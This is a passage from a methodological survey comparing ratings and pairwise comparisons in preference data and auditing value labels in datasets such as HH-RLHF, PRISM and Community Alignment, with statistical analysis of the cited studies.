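Some of the disagreement would probably have appeared if people had used the same method twice. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the agreement between ratings and choices in the table is 63%. This rough comparison suggests that changing the method caused little more disagreement than changing the annotator. Both figures are low, since unrelated ratings and choices would score about 56%.

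The pairs with inconsistent results also tended to be close in quality, where random error matters most. But not all the inconsistency looks random. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them singly marked the dense response down heavily for not following the instructions. The evaluation method also affected judgments of whole systems. When people compared responses, a system built on choices improved on the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and a system built on ratings by 5.3. When people rated responses singly, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points.

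### Model judges and irrelevant differences

A side-by-side judgment can reflect differences that the judge is supposed to ignore. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four language models as judges. They took responses that followed every formatting instruction in a prompt, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and had GPT-4 rewrite them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following every instruction. The judges had to assess only how well each response followed these instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

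When the judges scored each response alone, they gave both versions the same score in 85–93% of cases. When they saw both versions together, they called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to be objective. The larger judges were most susceptible to assertiveness, and the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

A second experiment used open-ended conversations. The researchers recorded which response each judge preferred, had another model add one of the three features to the losing response, and asked for a new judgment. The preference switched about 35% of the time when the judges compared the responses in pairs, but only about 9% of the time when they scored them separately.

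The first experiment is more convincing because the right answer was known. In the second, the rewriting may have improved some losing responses, so not every switch was necessarily a mistake. The 9% may also make separate scoring look more reliable than it is. A judge that gives every response a 6 is never distracted, but it also misses real differences. In Landesberg's data, comparison revealed real differences that separate scores had missed, but in this experiment it led judges to base preferences on irrelevant ones. The judges here were also open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, far weaker than current models.

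The experiment is more relevant to comparative labels than to preference data. People who provide preference data usually have more freedom than these judges, since they may prefer a response because it is assertive. But a labeller who must say which response puts more weight on family duty could pick the more assertive one even if both weight it equally.

A forced choice can also make a model appear to prefer one value to another. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models in the abstract which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they would put first. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. A study that allowed only two answers would have recorded all of these answers as preferences for one value.

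With those answers allowed, many models' remaining abstract answers produced a ranking of values that better matched their forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so few decisive answers remained for some models. A tie option filters out weak preferences, but if judges use it constantly, too few choices remain to rank the items.

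### Experts who judged the same paintings both ways

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same judges evaluate the same items with both methods. They divided 150 Chinese paintings into three categories of 50 and assigned five specialists to each category. The specialists rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including composition, coloration and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs from their category on the same aspects, with ties allowed.

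| Agreement between experts | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two experts' rankings (Spearman) | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Correlation between two experts' rankings (Kendall) | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same 612 pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Comparison does clearly better than rating on the Spearman correlations but only slightly better on the Kendall correlations. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert and aspect but received only one rating, so neither measure fairly tests a single comparison against a single rating. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of the random error, as it did for student essays.

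For a closer comparison, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's two ratings of a pair into a win or a tie. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was still higher for the experts' direct verdicts on the same pairs, at 0.373 against 0.306 for the converted ratings, so comparison seems to have a real but modest advantage.

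Part of the reason may be that the experts used the rating scale differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although every expert had first studied reference paintings that illustrated the levels of the scale. The share of ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. An expert who mostly uses the ends of the scale will give many paintings the same rating, which hides differences that the expert may well see. Familiarity may also have helped, because the experts always made the comparisons after the ratings.

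Comparisons took about 108 hours in total, roughly fifteen times as long as ratings, which took about seven. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.621, the standard formula for averaging predicts that the average ratings of two experts would correlate at about 0.77 with those of two others. That is slightly more than the 0.739 for comparisons, and collecting the extra ratings would only double the original rating time.

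Comparison helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with coloration. This suggests that comparison is more useful for qualities that are hard to define, which may include the weight a response puts on a value. But experts can agree because they share an irrelevant taste, and we have no independent measure of a painting's quality to rule this out.

The ratings were still needed to compare paintings across categories. Experts compared paintings only within a category, so the comparisons could not show whether a landscape was better than a flower painting, just as preference pairs cannot place responses to different prompts on one scale. Zhao and colleagues took a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points for all three categories.

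### Whether comparison reveals differences or magnifies them

Comparison clearly helps when one option is better by any reasonable standard. Hsee (1998) asked students how much they would pay for ice cream. One seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled. Another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflowed. Students who saw only one serving would pay more for the 7 ounces, and those who saw both would pay more for the 8. A similar reversal occurred with two dinner sets. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay more for the smaller one.

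In other cases, people's ratings of two options differ more when they compare the options than when each person sees only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine that they had published a book of poems. Some students considered several sales figures together and rated how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. Their average ratings were 3.34 for 80 copies and 8.54 for 240, a difference of 5.20 points. Students who considered only one figure gave average ratings of 7.14 for 80 copies and 7.86 for 240, a difference of 0.72.

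Hsee and Zhang argue that this happens with differences of degree but not with differences of kind. People can tell without a comparison that selling no books is bad and selling 80 is good. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They reproduced the result for book sales, but the experiment in which people copied lists of positive or negative words did not consistently show the predicted exaggeration.

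On this account, comparison would not exaggerate the difference between recommending a care home and recommending that the mother move in, because that is a difference in kind. But comparison might well exaggerate the difference between two responses that both recommend moving in and put slightly different weight on duty. A labeller who sees both could call one "much more dutiful", even though a reader who saw only one of them would notice nothing unusual.

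Hsee and colleagues argue that comparison is probably better for finding the most valuable option, but that separate judgment may be better for predicting how people will experience the option they get. In their example, a buyer in a shop can hear that an ugly pair of loudspeakers sounds slightly better than an attractive pair. At home, with nothing to compare them to, the buyer no longer notices the better sound but still sees the ugly speakers. Chatbot users are usually in the same position as the buyer at home, because they see only one response.

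The sensitivity of comparison is an advantage for a researcher who wants to recover the contrast, because a small difference in the weight on duty is part of the contrast even if no user would notice it. The risk is that the labeller reports a difference in tone as a difference in duty.

Researchers could measure that risk by adapting the experiment with formatting instructions. They could rewrite response A in a warmer tone without changing its advice or reasons, then ask labellers which version puts more weight on family duty, with "equal" as an option. Labellers who often pick the warmer version are reporting a difference in duty that isn't there. The same labellers could also rate each version alone, after seeing examples from both ends of the scale, then repeat both tasks with responses that do put different weight on family duty. A method that shows no difference between the two versions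 of A is useful only if it also detects these real differences.

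## Audits that label each response on its own

Researchers who audit a preference dataset usually cannot question the judges. Some label each response separately and compare the label totals for chosen and rejected responses. Several audits of HH-RLHF have used separate labels.

### How Value Imprint labelled HH-RLHF

To build the seven categories of Value Imprint, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals, mostly of philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and narrowed 2,361 articles to 120. They noted the main value each article discussed and grouped these values into the categories. Five researchers assigned each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF to a single category. To check their consistency, all five first labelled the same 200 texts. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

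Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the hand labels, using RoBERTa, a small language model. They report that it labelled 80% of the test texts correctly. It did best on justice and rights, with an F1 score of 0.88, and worst on empathy and helpfulness, with 0.63. (F1 falls when a classifier misses texts that belong in a category or adds texts that don't.) They ran the classifier on all 338,704 texts in HH-RLHF, half of them chosen and half rejected, and on two other datasets. When they checked 500 of the results by hand, 84% were correct.

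| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The chosen and rejected shares in the table differ by at most 0.13 percentage points, which is far smaller than the classifier's errors. The five researchers put 3.1% of the texts in their random sample under justice and rights and 37.0% under information seeking. The classifier's shares for the whole dataset are 1.8% and 31.8%.

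### What equal totals leave open

If a label appears equally often in the chosen and rejected texts, that only means that, among pairs where just one text has the label, that text is chosen half the time. Equal totals don't show how many such pairs there are, so the chosen and rejected texts may still express different values.

Suppose that a dataset has 100 pairs, and that 34 chosen texts and 34 rejected texts have the label Wisdom/Knowledge. These totals could arise in many ways, including the following three:

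| Texts with the label | Labels always match | Labels often match | Labels never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 34 pairs | 20 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Only the chosen text | 0 pairs | 14 pairs | 34 pairs |
| Only the rejected text | 0 pairs | 14 pairs | 34 pairs |
| Neither | 66 pairs | 52 pairs | 32 pairs |

If the two responses in each pair always match on this label, it can't help explain any of the 100 choices. If the label never applies to both, then only one response has it in 68 of the pairs, and judges chose that response in 34 of them. That would be good evidence that judges have no overall preference for the label.

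Small gaps between totals are just as ambiguous. The 0.13-point gap for Wisdom/Knowledge amounts to about 220 of the 169,352 pairs. If only 1,000 pairs differ in this label, the response with the label won 610 of them, which is a clear preference. If 50,000 pairs differ, it won 25,110, which is about half.

A table that crosses the chosen text's label with the rejected text's label would show which categories were compared and how often each won. With seven categories, it has 49 cells. The seven on the diagonal count the pairs whose texts share a label, and the others show, for example, how often Duty/Accountability beat Civility/Tolerance and how often it lost. We need all the cells because a category's total wins and losses can be equal even when every matchup is one-sided. Suppose duty always beats civility, civility always beats empathy and empathy always beats duty, in ten pairs each.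 Each of the three then has ten wins and ten losses.

Obi and colleagues released labels for both the chosen and the rejected texts, so other researchers could build this table if the files keep the pairs in order. Classifier errors would likely create some false differences. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and its errors on the two texts are independent, it will label exactly one of them correctly in 32% of pairs. Two texts that deserve the same label would then get different labels at least 32% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since the texts overlap so much, but hand-labeling both texts in a few hundred pairs would be safer.

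### Labels that mostly describe the request

In most HH-RLHF pairs, both responses probably have the same label, because Obi and colleagues define several categories largely by what the user wants. Information Seeking covers information for immediate use, such as directions to the airport, while Wisdom/Knowledge covers learning for its own sake, such as how rain forms. These two categories account for about two thirds of HH-RLHF, and a reply can hardly change why the user asked. Similarly, Empathy & Helpfulness includes cases where users want the assistant to empathise with them.

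Under other definitions, the label can depend more on the reply. In one text labelled Duty/Accountability, a user wants to rob their dentist and the assistant objects that this is a crime. A reply that helped plan the robbery might not get that label. But the annotators also put an unethical answer about women under civility and tolerance, so even a helpful reply to the robber may keep the label because of the request.

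Both recommendations in the care-home pair would probably get the same label, since empathy or well-being would fit either one. The agreement of 0.85 was measured on mixed prompts, so we can infer little from it about differences within pairs.

The classifier's input may not have included the part where the texts differ. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is perhaps 550 characters of English. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report median lengths of 739 characters for chosen texts and 716 for rejected ones. If the classifier kept the beginning of each text, as such software normally does, it cut off the end of more than half of them. If the shared conversation filled all 128 tokens, the two shortened texts would be identical and get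 the same label.

This is only a possibility, because Obi and colleagues give the limit but don't say which part of a long text they kept. It would be easy to count the pairs whose first 128 tokens are the same.

### What separate labels can describe

The audit is much better suited to showing what kinds of conversation a dataset covers. Coverage concerns the prompts, the first of the three steps that produce a preference dataset. The shares for justice and rights correspond to about 3,000 chosen texts in HH-RLHF, 90 texts in Alpaca GPT-4 and only eight in WebGPT. Even without comparing responses, we can see that eight texts can teach a model very little about justice.

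For two of the three datasets, the audit could measure only coverage. Alpaca GPT-4 has one response per instruction, and Obi and colleagues labelled only one of the two answers to each WebGPT question. They also warn users to treat the labels as "pointers" for choosing data, not as absolutes. This is reasonable, but more modest than their claim that the audit reveals the values "embedded" in the data. A dataset can contain many conversations about duty in which judges consistently chose the less dutiful reply.

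Coverage also depends heavily on the instructions given to the people who wrote the prompts. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) explains that HH-RLHF combines two collections. For about 73% of the data, workers asked the chatbot for advice or help and picked the more helpful response. For the rest, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two. Those instructions would make requests for information dominate the dataset whatever the judges valued.

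Separate labels can also measure the overall level of a pair, which comparisons cannot. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled about 4,200 of the chosen texts from the second collection, the ones that judges had considered less harmful:

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the assistant avoided harm only by failing, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
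- In 43.7%, the reply was harmful, and Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that judges chose it only because the alternative was worse.

Labeling each response on its own reveals that many of the winners were bad, which the choices alone don't show. This matters because some developers first train a model to imitate the chosen responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments. But the labels alone don't show that judges liked harmful replies, because the judges may have rejected something more harmful each time.

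### Helpfulness, refusals and length

Researchers can also compare separate labels within each pair instead of adding them up. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. Judges were choosing for these two qualities, which a reply can change, unlike the user's reason for asking. If only one text in a pair has a feature, Revel and colleagues count the labeller as preferring that text. If both or neither have it, they count the labeller as indifferent.

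These preferences matched the judges' choices on 86% of the pairs that a reward model ranked the same way as the judges both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the labeller and the reward model reflect the same standard of helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes differs from the judges'.

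Oprea and Bâra compared simpler features of the chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF. Chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Refusal rates are nearly equal, at around 72–73%, and polite phrases appear about equally often. Sentiment has a correlation of only 0.017 with whether a text was chosen. Toxicity is close to zero for most texts in both groups, although the rejected ones include more extreme cases.

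The lengths probably include the shared conversation, because the sample entries do. Including it leaves the 16-character difference unchanged but makes it smaller as a percentage. If the shared part averaged 700 characters, the replies would average 256 and 240, a difference of almost 7%.

The refusal rate is harder to believe, because most of the texts come from conversations in which people asked for advice or help. Even in the other collection, Chehbouni and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the chosen texts refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Oprea and Bâra's measure may have picked up phrases from anywhere in the conversation. So labeling each text on its own may be a poor way to estimate how common something is, even if the label treats chosen and rejected texts alike.

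Features with nearly equal totals still helped predict choices. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models to pick the chosen text, with and without these features. The best model was right for 72% of pairs with the text alone, 74% with the refusal measure added, 75% with length added, and 83% with length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt all added. The size of the last gain is surprising, since the text from which the features came was already an input.

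This could happen if judges want opposite things in the two collections. Suppose exactly one response is a refusal in 50 pairs from each collection. If judges pick the refusal in 10 pairs from the collection where they want help and in 40 from the one where they want to avoid harm, refusals win 50 of the 100 pairs. Refusals and other responses win equally often, although judges have strong preferences about refusals in both collections. A model that can recognise a dangerous request could use the refusal measure to predict most of these choices. The same could be true of values, so any cross-table should keep the two collections separate.

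### Distances between value profiles

A researcher can label both responses in each pair and calculate how far apart they are, instead of comparing totals. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, as part of Re3Culture, a project on the values of people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which each participant wrote an opening message, rated responses from up to four chatbots, and later wrote feedback on the conversation. They took 200 participants and kept only conversations about the participants' own values or a controversial subject, where values should matter most.

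GPT-5.4 read each response and the conversation before it, then listed one to five principles that the response endorsed, in order of importance. The researchers matched each principle to the closest entry in a codebook. The main text describes the results as profiles of Schwartz's values, but the appendix describes a shared codebook of principles. The top principle counted twice as much as each of the others, and the weights in each profile added up to one.

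For the care-home pair, A's profile might be two thirds duty to parents and one third safety, and B's two thirds independence and one third safety. One distance Yao and colleagues define is the share of one profile that would have to change to match the other, here two thirds. Another counts a change between similar principles as smaller than one between unrelated principles.

This kind of profile can distinguish texts that would get the same stance label. Two participants in Re3Culture both wrote that media companies should answer for spreading misinformation, but one put accuracy first and the other public safety and order. Bhatia and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF used stance labels, and would count both answers as support. Yao and colleagues picked this example because similar answers reflected different values, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

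A separate call to GPT-5.4 identified the reasons participants gave in their feedback for preferring a response. Across 775 conversations, participants mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%, factuality in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4% and agreement with their values in 11.4%. Yao and colleagues then divided the data into four groups by the distance between the chosen and rejected responses. The last column is an estimate that assumes groups of equal size.

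| Distance between the value profiles | Feedback that cites values | Approximate number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5.7% | 11 of 194 |
| Second smallest | 15.5% | 30 of 194 |
| Second largest | 13.9% | 27 of 194 |
| Largest | 10.4% | 20 of 194 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that the share doesn't rise steadily with distance, and conclude that preferences are not a reliable sign of agreement on values. The low overall figure supports this conclusion better than the pattern across the groups does. In groups of this size, a gap as large as that between 5.7% and 15.5% would rarely arise by chance, but the later fall to 10.4% easily could. The data are therefore compatible with people seldom mentioning values when the responses express nearly the same ones, and mentioning them two or three times as often when they don't. If so, the profiles capture part of the real difference.

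### Errors in the profiles

The low figure in the last group may result from how Yao and colleagues treated responses that endorse no principle, for instance because the chatbot declines to take a position. If only one of two responses has an empty profile, they set the distance to 1, the maximum, though they acknowledge that this is a convention and not evidence that the responses disagree. A participant who prefers a real answer to an evasive one will probably call it more helpful. If 50 of the 194 conversations in the last group had one empty profile and none of their feedback mentioned values, the share among the other 144 would be 13.9%, the same as in the group before.

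The order of the principles is another likely source of error. In a different part of the project, participants wrote answers and ranked the values behind them. An automated judge rated 95.3% of the answers as compatible with the ranking, and still rated 84.5% as compatible after the researchers swapped the top two values. So an answer often doesn't show which value its author put first, but the profiles give that value double weight. If GPT-5.4 had listed safety first for both care-home responses, followed by duty for A and independence for B, the distance would have been one third instead of two thirds.

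Errors like these move pairs into the wrong group, which tends to hide any real relationship between distance and stated reasons. A more basic limitation is that distance can show that A and B express different values, but not which is closer to the participant's own. Someone who believes in both family duty and independence may see a large difference between the responses and choose the one with better information about care homes.

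### Reasons that people leave out

The 11.4% figure counts only the reasons that people thought to write down. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed another part of PRISM, in which participants rated from 1 to 100 how important each of seven reasons was for their choice. Agreement with their values averaged 67.0, compared with 82.6 for helpfulness. Values still came well behind helpfulness, but the gap was much smaller than in the written feedback.

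Neither figure measures the value signal. People may leave out a reason because it seems obvious or embarrassing, and a direct question may prompt them to endorse a reason that didn't influence them. The average of 67.0 also covers conversations on any subject. Participants could skip the question about values if it didn't apply, and they did so in 21% of the conversations without a set theme.

Chen and colleagues also found that the reasons people gave were only weakly related to measurable features of the text. Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length went with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100, but the correlation-like measure between length and the stated reasons was only 0.045. If people can reward length without mentioning it, they may also reward values without mentioning them.

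The study also tested automatic labels against what people said they wanted. Before their conversations, participants rated how much they cared about seven attributes, such as creativity, safety and reflecting their values. Chen and colleagues designed a text measure for each attribute and checked whether scoring higher on an attribute raised a response's rating more among people who cared more about it. They found no clear effect on average. The estimate was 0.09 rating points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), even though the analysis compared only responses to the same prompt.

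Replacing the text measures with other participants' opinions of the chatbot that wrote the response changed the result to an average effect of 0.93 points, which was clearly different from zero. Part of the improvement may come from averaging many people's opinions, and these opinions describe a chatbot's responses in general rather than a particular text.

Another possible explanation is that the text measure for values scored how similar a response was in meaning to the participant's description of themselves. If a participant had written that they were devoted to their family, both care-home responses would probably have scored high, because both are about family. A measure like this is close to a topical label, so its failure to predict ratings is only weak evidence that people ignore their values when they choose.

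## Audits that start from the difference between responses

An audit that labels each response alone usually starts with a list of categories, such as the seven in Value Imprint, so it cannot detect a difference that isn't on the list. The alternative is to let software find how paired responses differ and to name the differences afterwards. Movva and colleagues did this for seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems.

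### From two embeddings to a named feature

An embedding model first converts each response separately into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues then subtract response B's numbers from response A's. For the care-home pair, this should cancel much of what the responses share, such as the ageing mother and the question of where she should live, as the topic cancels in the Bradley-Terry model.

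The 1,536 differences mean nothing to a human reader. To make sense of them, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable parts. Here it learns 32 directions, d1 to d32, and rebuilds each difference as a weighted sum:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + z32·d32

Each direction is a feature on which responses in the dataset tend to differ, and its weight z measures how far a particular pair differs on it. For a typical pair, only about four of the 32 weights are nonzero. A weight is positive if A shows more of the feature and negative if B does. If one feature were "stresses what children owe their parents", the care-home pair would have a positive weight on it, and swapping A and B would make the weight negative.

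The features have no names at first, so for each one a language model reads five pairs with large weights and describes what most clearly distinguishes the two responses. To check the description, Movva and colleagues have another model read 300 new pairs and pick the response that fits it better, or neither. They discard the feature if these comparative labels don't correlate significantly with its weights.

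So far the procedure has used only the responses, so it finds measurable preferences. To find expressed preferences, the researchers relate each feature to the choices with a logistic regression:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The function σ converts a score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and ℓ is the difference in word count. With ℓ included, β measures how a feature relates to winning among pairs with the same difference in length, so it isn't inflated merely because the feature is common in long responses. The results are changes in win rate. If A wins 45% of the time when B shows more of a feature and 55% when A shows more, the change is 10 percentage points.

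### How much of the contrast survives separate embedding

An embedding is like a label for a single text, made up of 1,536 graded scores. If processing two responses separately destroyed the contrast between them, subtracting one embedding from the other would not help predict choices.

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well their model predicted the judge's choices. AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the judge chose A than in a random pair where the judge chose B. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For comparison, they trained a reward model from a language model with three billion parameters.

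| Dataset | Reward model | Embedding differences | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

On average, the 32 features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain over guessing and 67% of the reward model's. On Chatbot Arena, the embedding differences predict almost as well as the reward model. Every method in the table processes the two responses separately, including the reward model, which scores them one at a time. Separate processing can therefore preserve much of the contrast between responses if the representation is rich enough and the researcher keeps track of which responses belong together. If someone shuffled the rejected responses among the prompts, subtraction would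 compare advice about a mother with advice about a printer, and most of the difference would be topic.

The regression predicted choices less well when its input was both embeddings instead of their difference. The two embeddings contain the difference and the level that the responses share. Because A and B are in random order, the shared level cannot help a linear model predict which of them won, so it only adds noise for the regression to fit.

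Including the prompt in the embeddings brought no consistent benefit either. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because responses often reveal the important details of the request. The result doesn't show that the prompt is irrelevant, because their regression gives each difference the same effect for every prompt. That may be one reason the features achieve only 30% of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF. Judges may want refusals in one of that dataset's collections and not in the other, and a reward model can learn both patterns from the prompts, while the regression has only one weight for refusals.

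Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that embeddings can hold much more information than subtraction extracts. They had three language models choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The 32 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on embedding differences predicted these choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the choices from separate embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. Features extracted from this network reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84.

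The network predicted better, but its features were much harder to interpret. Wedgwood and colleagues could reliably describe 18 of the 32 autoencoder features, but at most six of the 32 from the network. A researcher who wants to know which values a dataset favours needs features that can be described, so the simpler autoencoder method may be more useful despite its weaker predictions.

Even a rich embedding can place opposite stances close together. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, took statements by participants in online deliberations and produced two variants of each, one that kept the wording but reversed the stance and one that kept the stance but changed the wording. In one example, the original statement was that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. A common embedding model gave it a similarity of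 0.87 to the version with "illegal" and 0.82 to a paraphrase with the same opinion. Over 875 such sets, four embedding models placed the variant with the same stance closer to the original between 6% and 48% of the time.

The embeddings still contained the stance, however. Blair and colleagues treat similarity as the sum of two parts, one reflecting stance and the other reflecting wording and style. The usual measure weights both parts equally, so a large overlap in wording can outweigh a reversal of stance. When votes on a topic were available, the researchers used them to learn which few dimensions of the unchanged embedding mattered for agreement. On those dimensions, similarity to the "illegal" version fell to −0.74 and similarity to the paraphrase rose to 0.99.

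An autoencoder with only 32 features may miss small or rare differences, because it learns to rebuild the largest and most frequent ones. If two care-home responses used nearly the same words to recommend opposite things, their embeddings might differ only slightly, and the autoencoder could easily leave that difference out.

### What judges could choose between, and what they chose

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found that the two datasets measure different preferences. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and the responses often differ in whether they engage with a subject such as abortion or religion. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment or social justice.

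The next table gives some of the expressed preferences. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the feature occurs.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
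| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over abstract advice on mindset | +17 points | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

The second row shows the advantage of looking within pairs. In the 9% of pairs in Oprea and Bâra's audit of HH-RLHF where one response was more willing to go along with a violent or illegal request, judges clearly tended to choose the other. Refusals were about equally common among the chosen and rejected texts overall, so comparing those rates alone might suggest that judges were indifferent to refusals.

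Visitors to Chatbot Arena had the opposite preference. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest weights on the refusal feature and found that one response often refused a toxic request while the other fulfilled it. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the response that fulfilled the request.

To compare more features across datasets, the researchers took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and had a language model label which response showed more of each feature. A flippant joke raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms did better on Reddit and worse on Community Alignment. Developers often combine preference datasets for training, so they may be training models on opposite preferences.

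We can learn little about values from these comparisons unless the features match what judges had in mind. Community Alignment lets us check this because its annotators explained many of their choices, and the autoencoder never received the explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the features on which the responses differed. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked features on which the responses did not differ. The 33.3% shows how easily a broad feature description fits a short explanation, so the 27-point gap is a better measure of success than the 60.4%.

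Movva and colleagues also tested what happens if developers act on a feature. They took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest weights on the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the altered dataset. The swaps raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Performance on the other parts of the test did not clearly change.

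This was an experiment, so it shows that the original labels on those pairs caused much of the reward model's preference for unsafe responses. It does not show why the visitors voted that way. Some may have wanted the harmful content, while others may have disliked being lectured or preferred any answer to none.

### A contrast that looks like a value

The largest effect in the table is the 34-point loss for responses that stress sustainability. Judging from the prompts, these responses may have lost because sustainability had little to do with the questions. One user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Irrelevance is a simpler explanation than indifference to the environment, which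 Movva and colleagues doubt partly because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The feature correctly describes how the responses differ, but the judges were probably reacting to relevance. The way the project produced its responses may have contributed, since a language model that has to write four responses with diverse values may add an environmental value even to an answer about web design. If it had added reminders of family duty to advice about printer settings, family duty would have looked just as unpopular. A reward model trained on such pairs could then give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, or duty, even where it is relevant.

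Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not the feature caused people's choices. Controlling for length doesn't solve this problem, because relevance, tone and accuracy can still vary along with the feature.

Values may still explain part of the sustainability effect. When the researchers let a feature's effect vary between groups of annotators, the effect of sustainability differed significantly by politics and by country. The effect of traditional, cautious choices that respect authority also differed significantly by country, and the effect of cultural or spiritual reflections differed significantly by politics. Both features are plausibly linked to values. Irrelevance alone would not obviously explain why politics matters. But annotators also wrote the prompts, so an environmental response might be relevant more often for one group than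 for another.

Individual annotators were most divided over whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, which is a matter of formatting rather than values. Most preferred lists, but by the model's estimate, 18% preferred paragraphs.

One way to separate relevance from values is to check whether sustainability also loses when both responses are about the environment. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a method that could do this with features from single responses. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in a language model's internal activity as it processes each response, then compute the sum and the difference of the two responses' features. The sum measures how much the pair as a whole involves a feature, and the difference records which response shows it.

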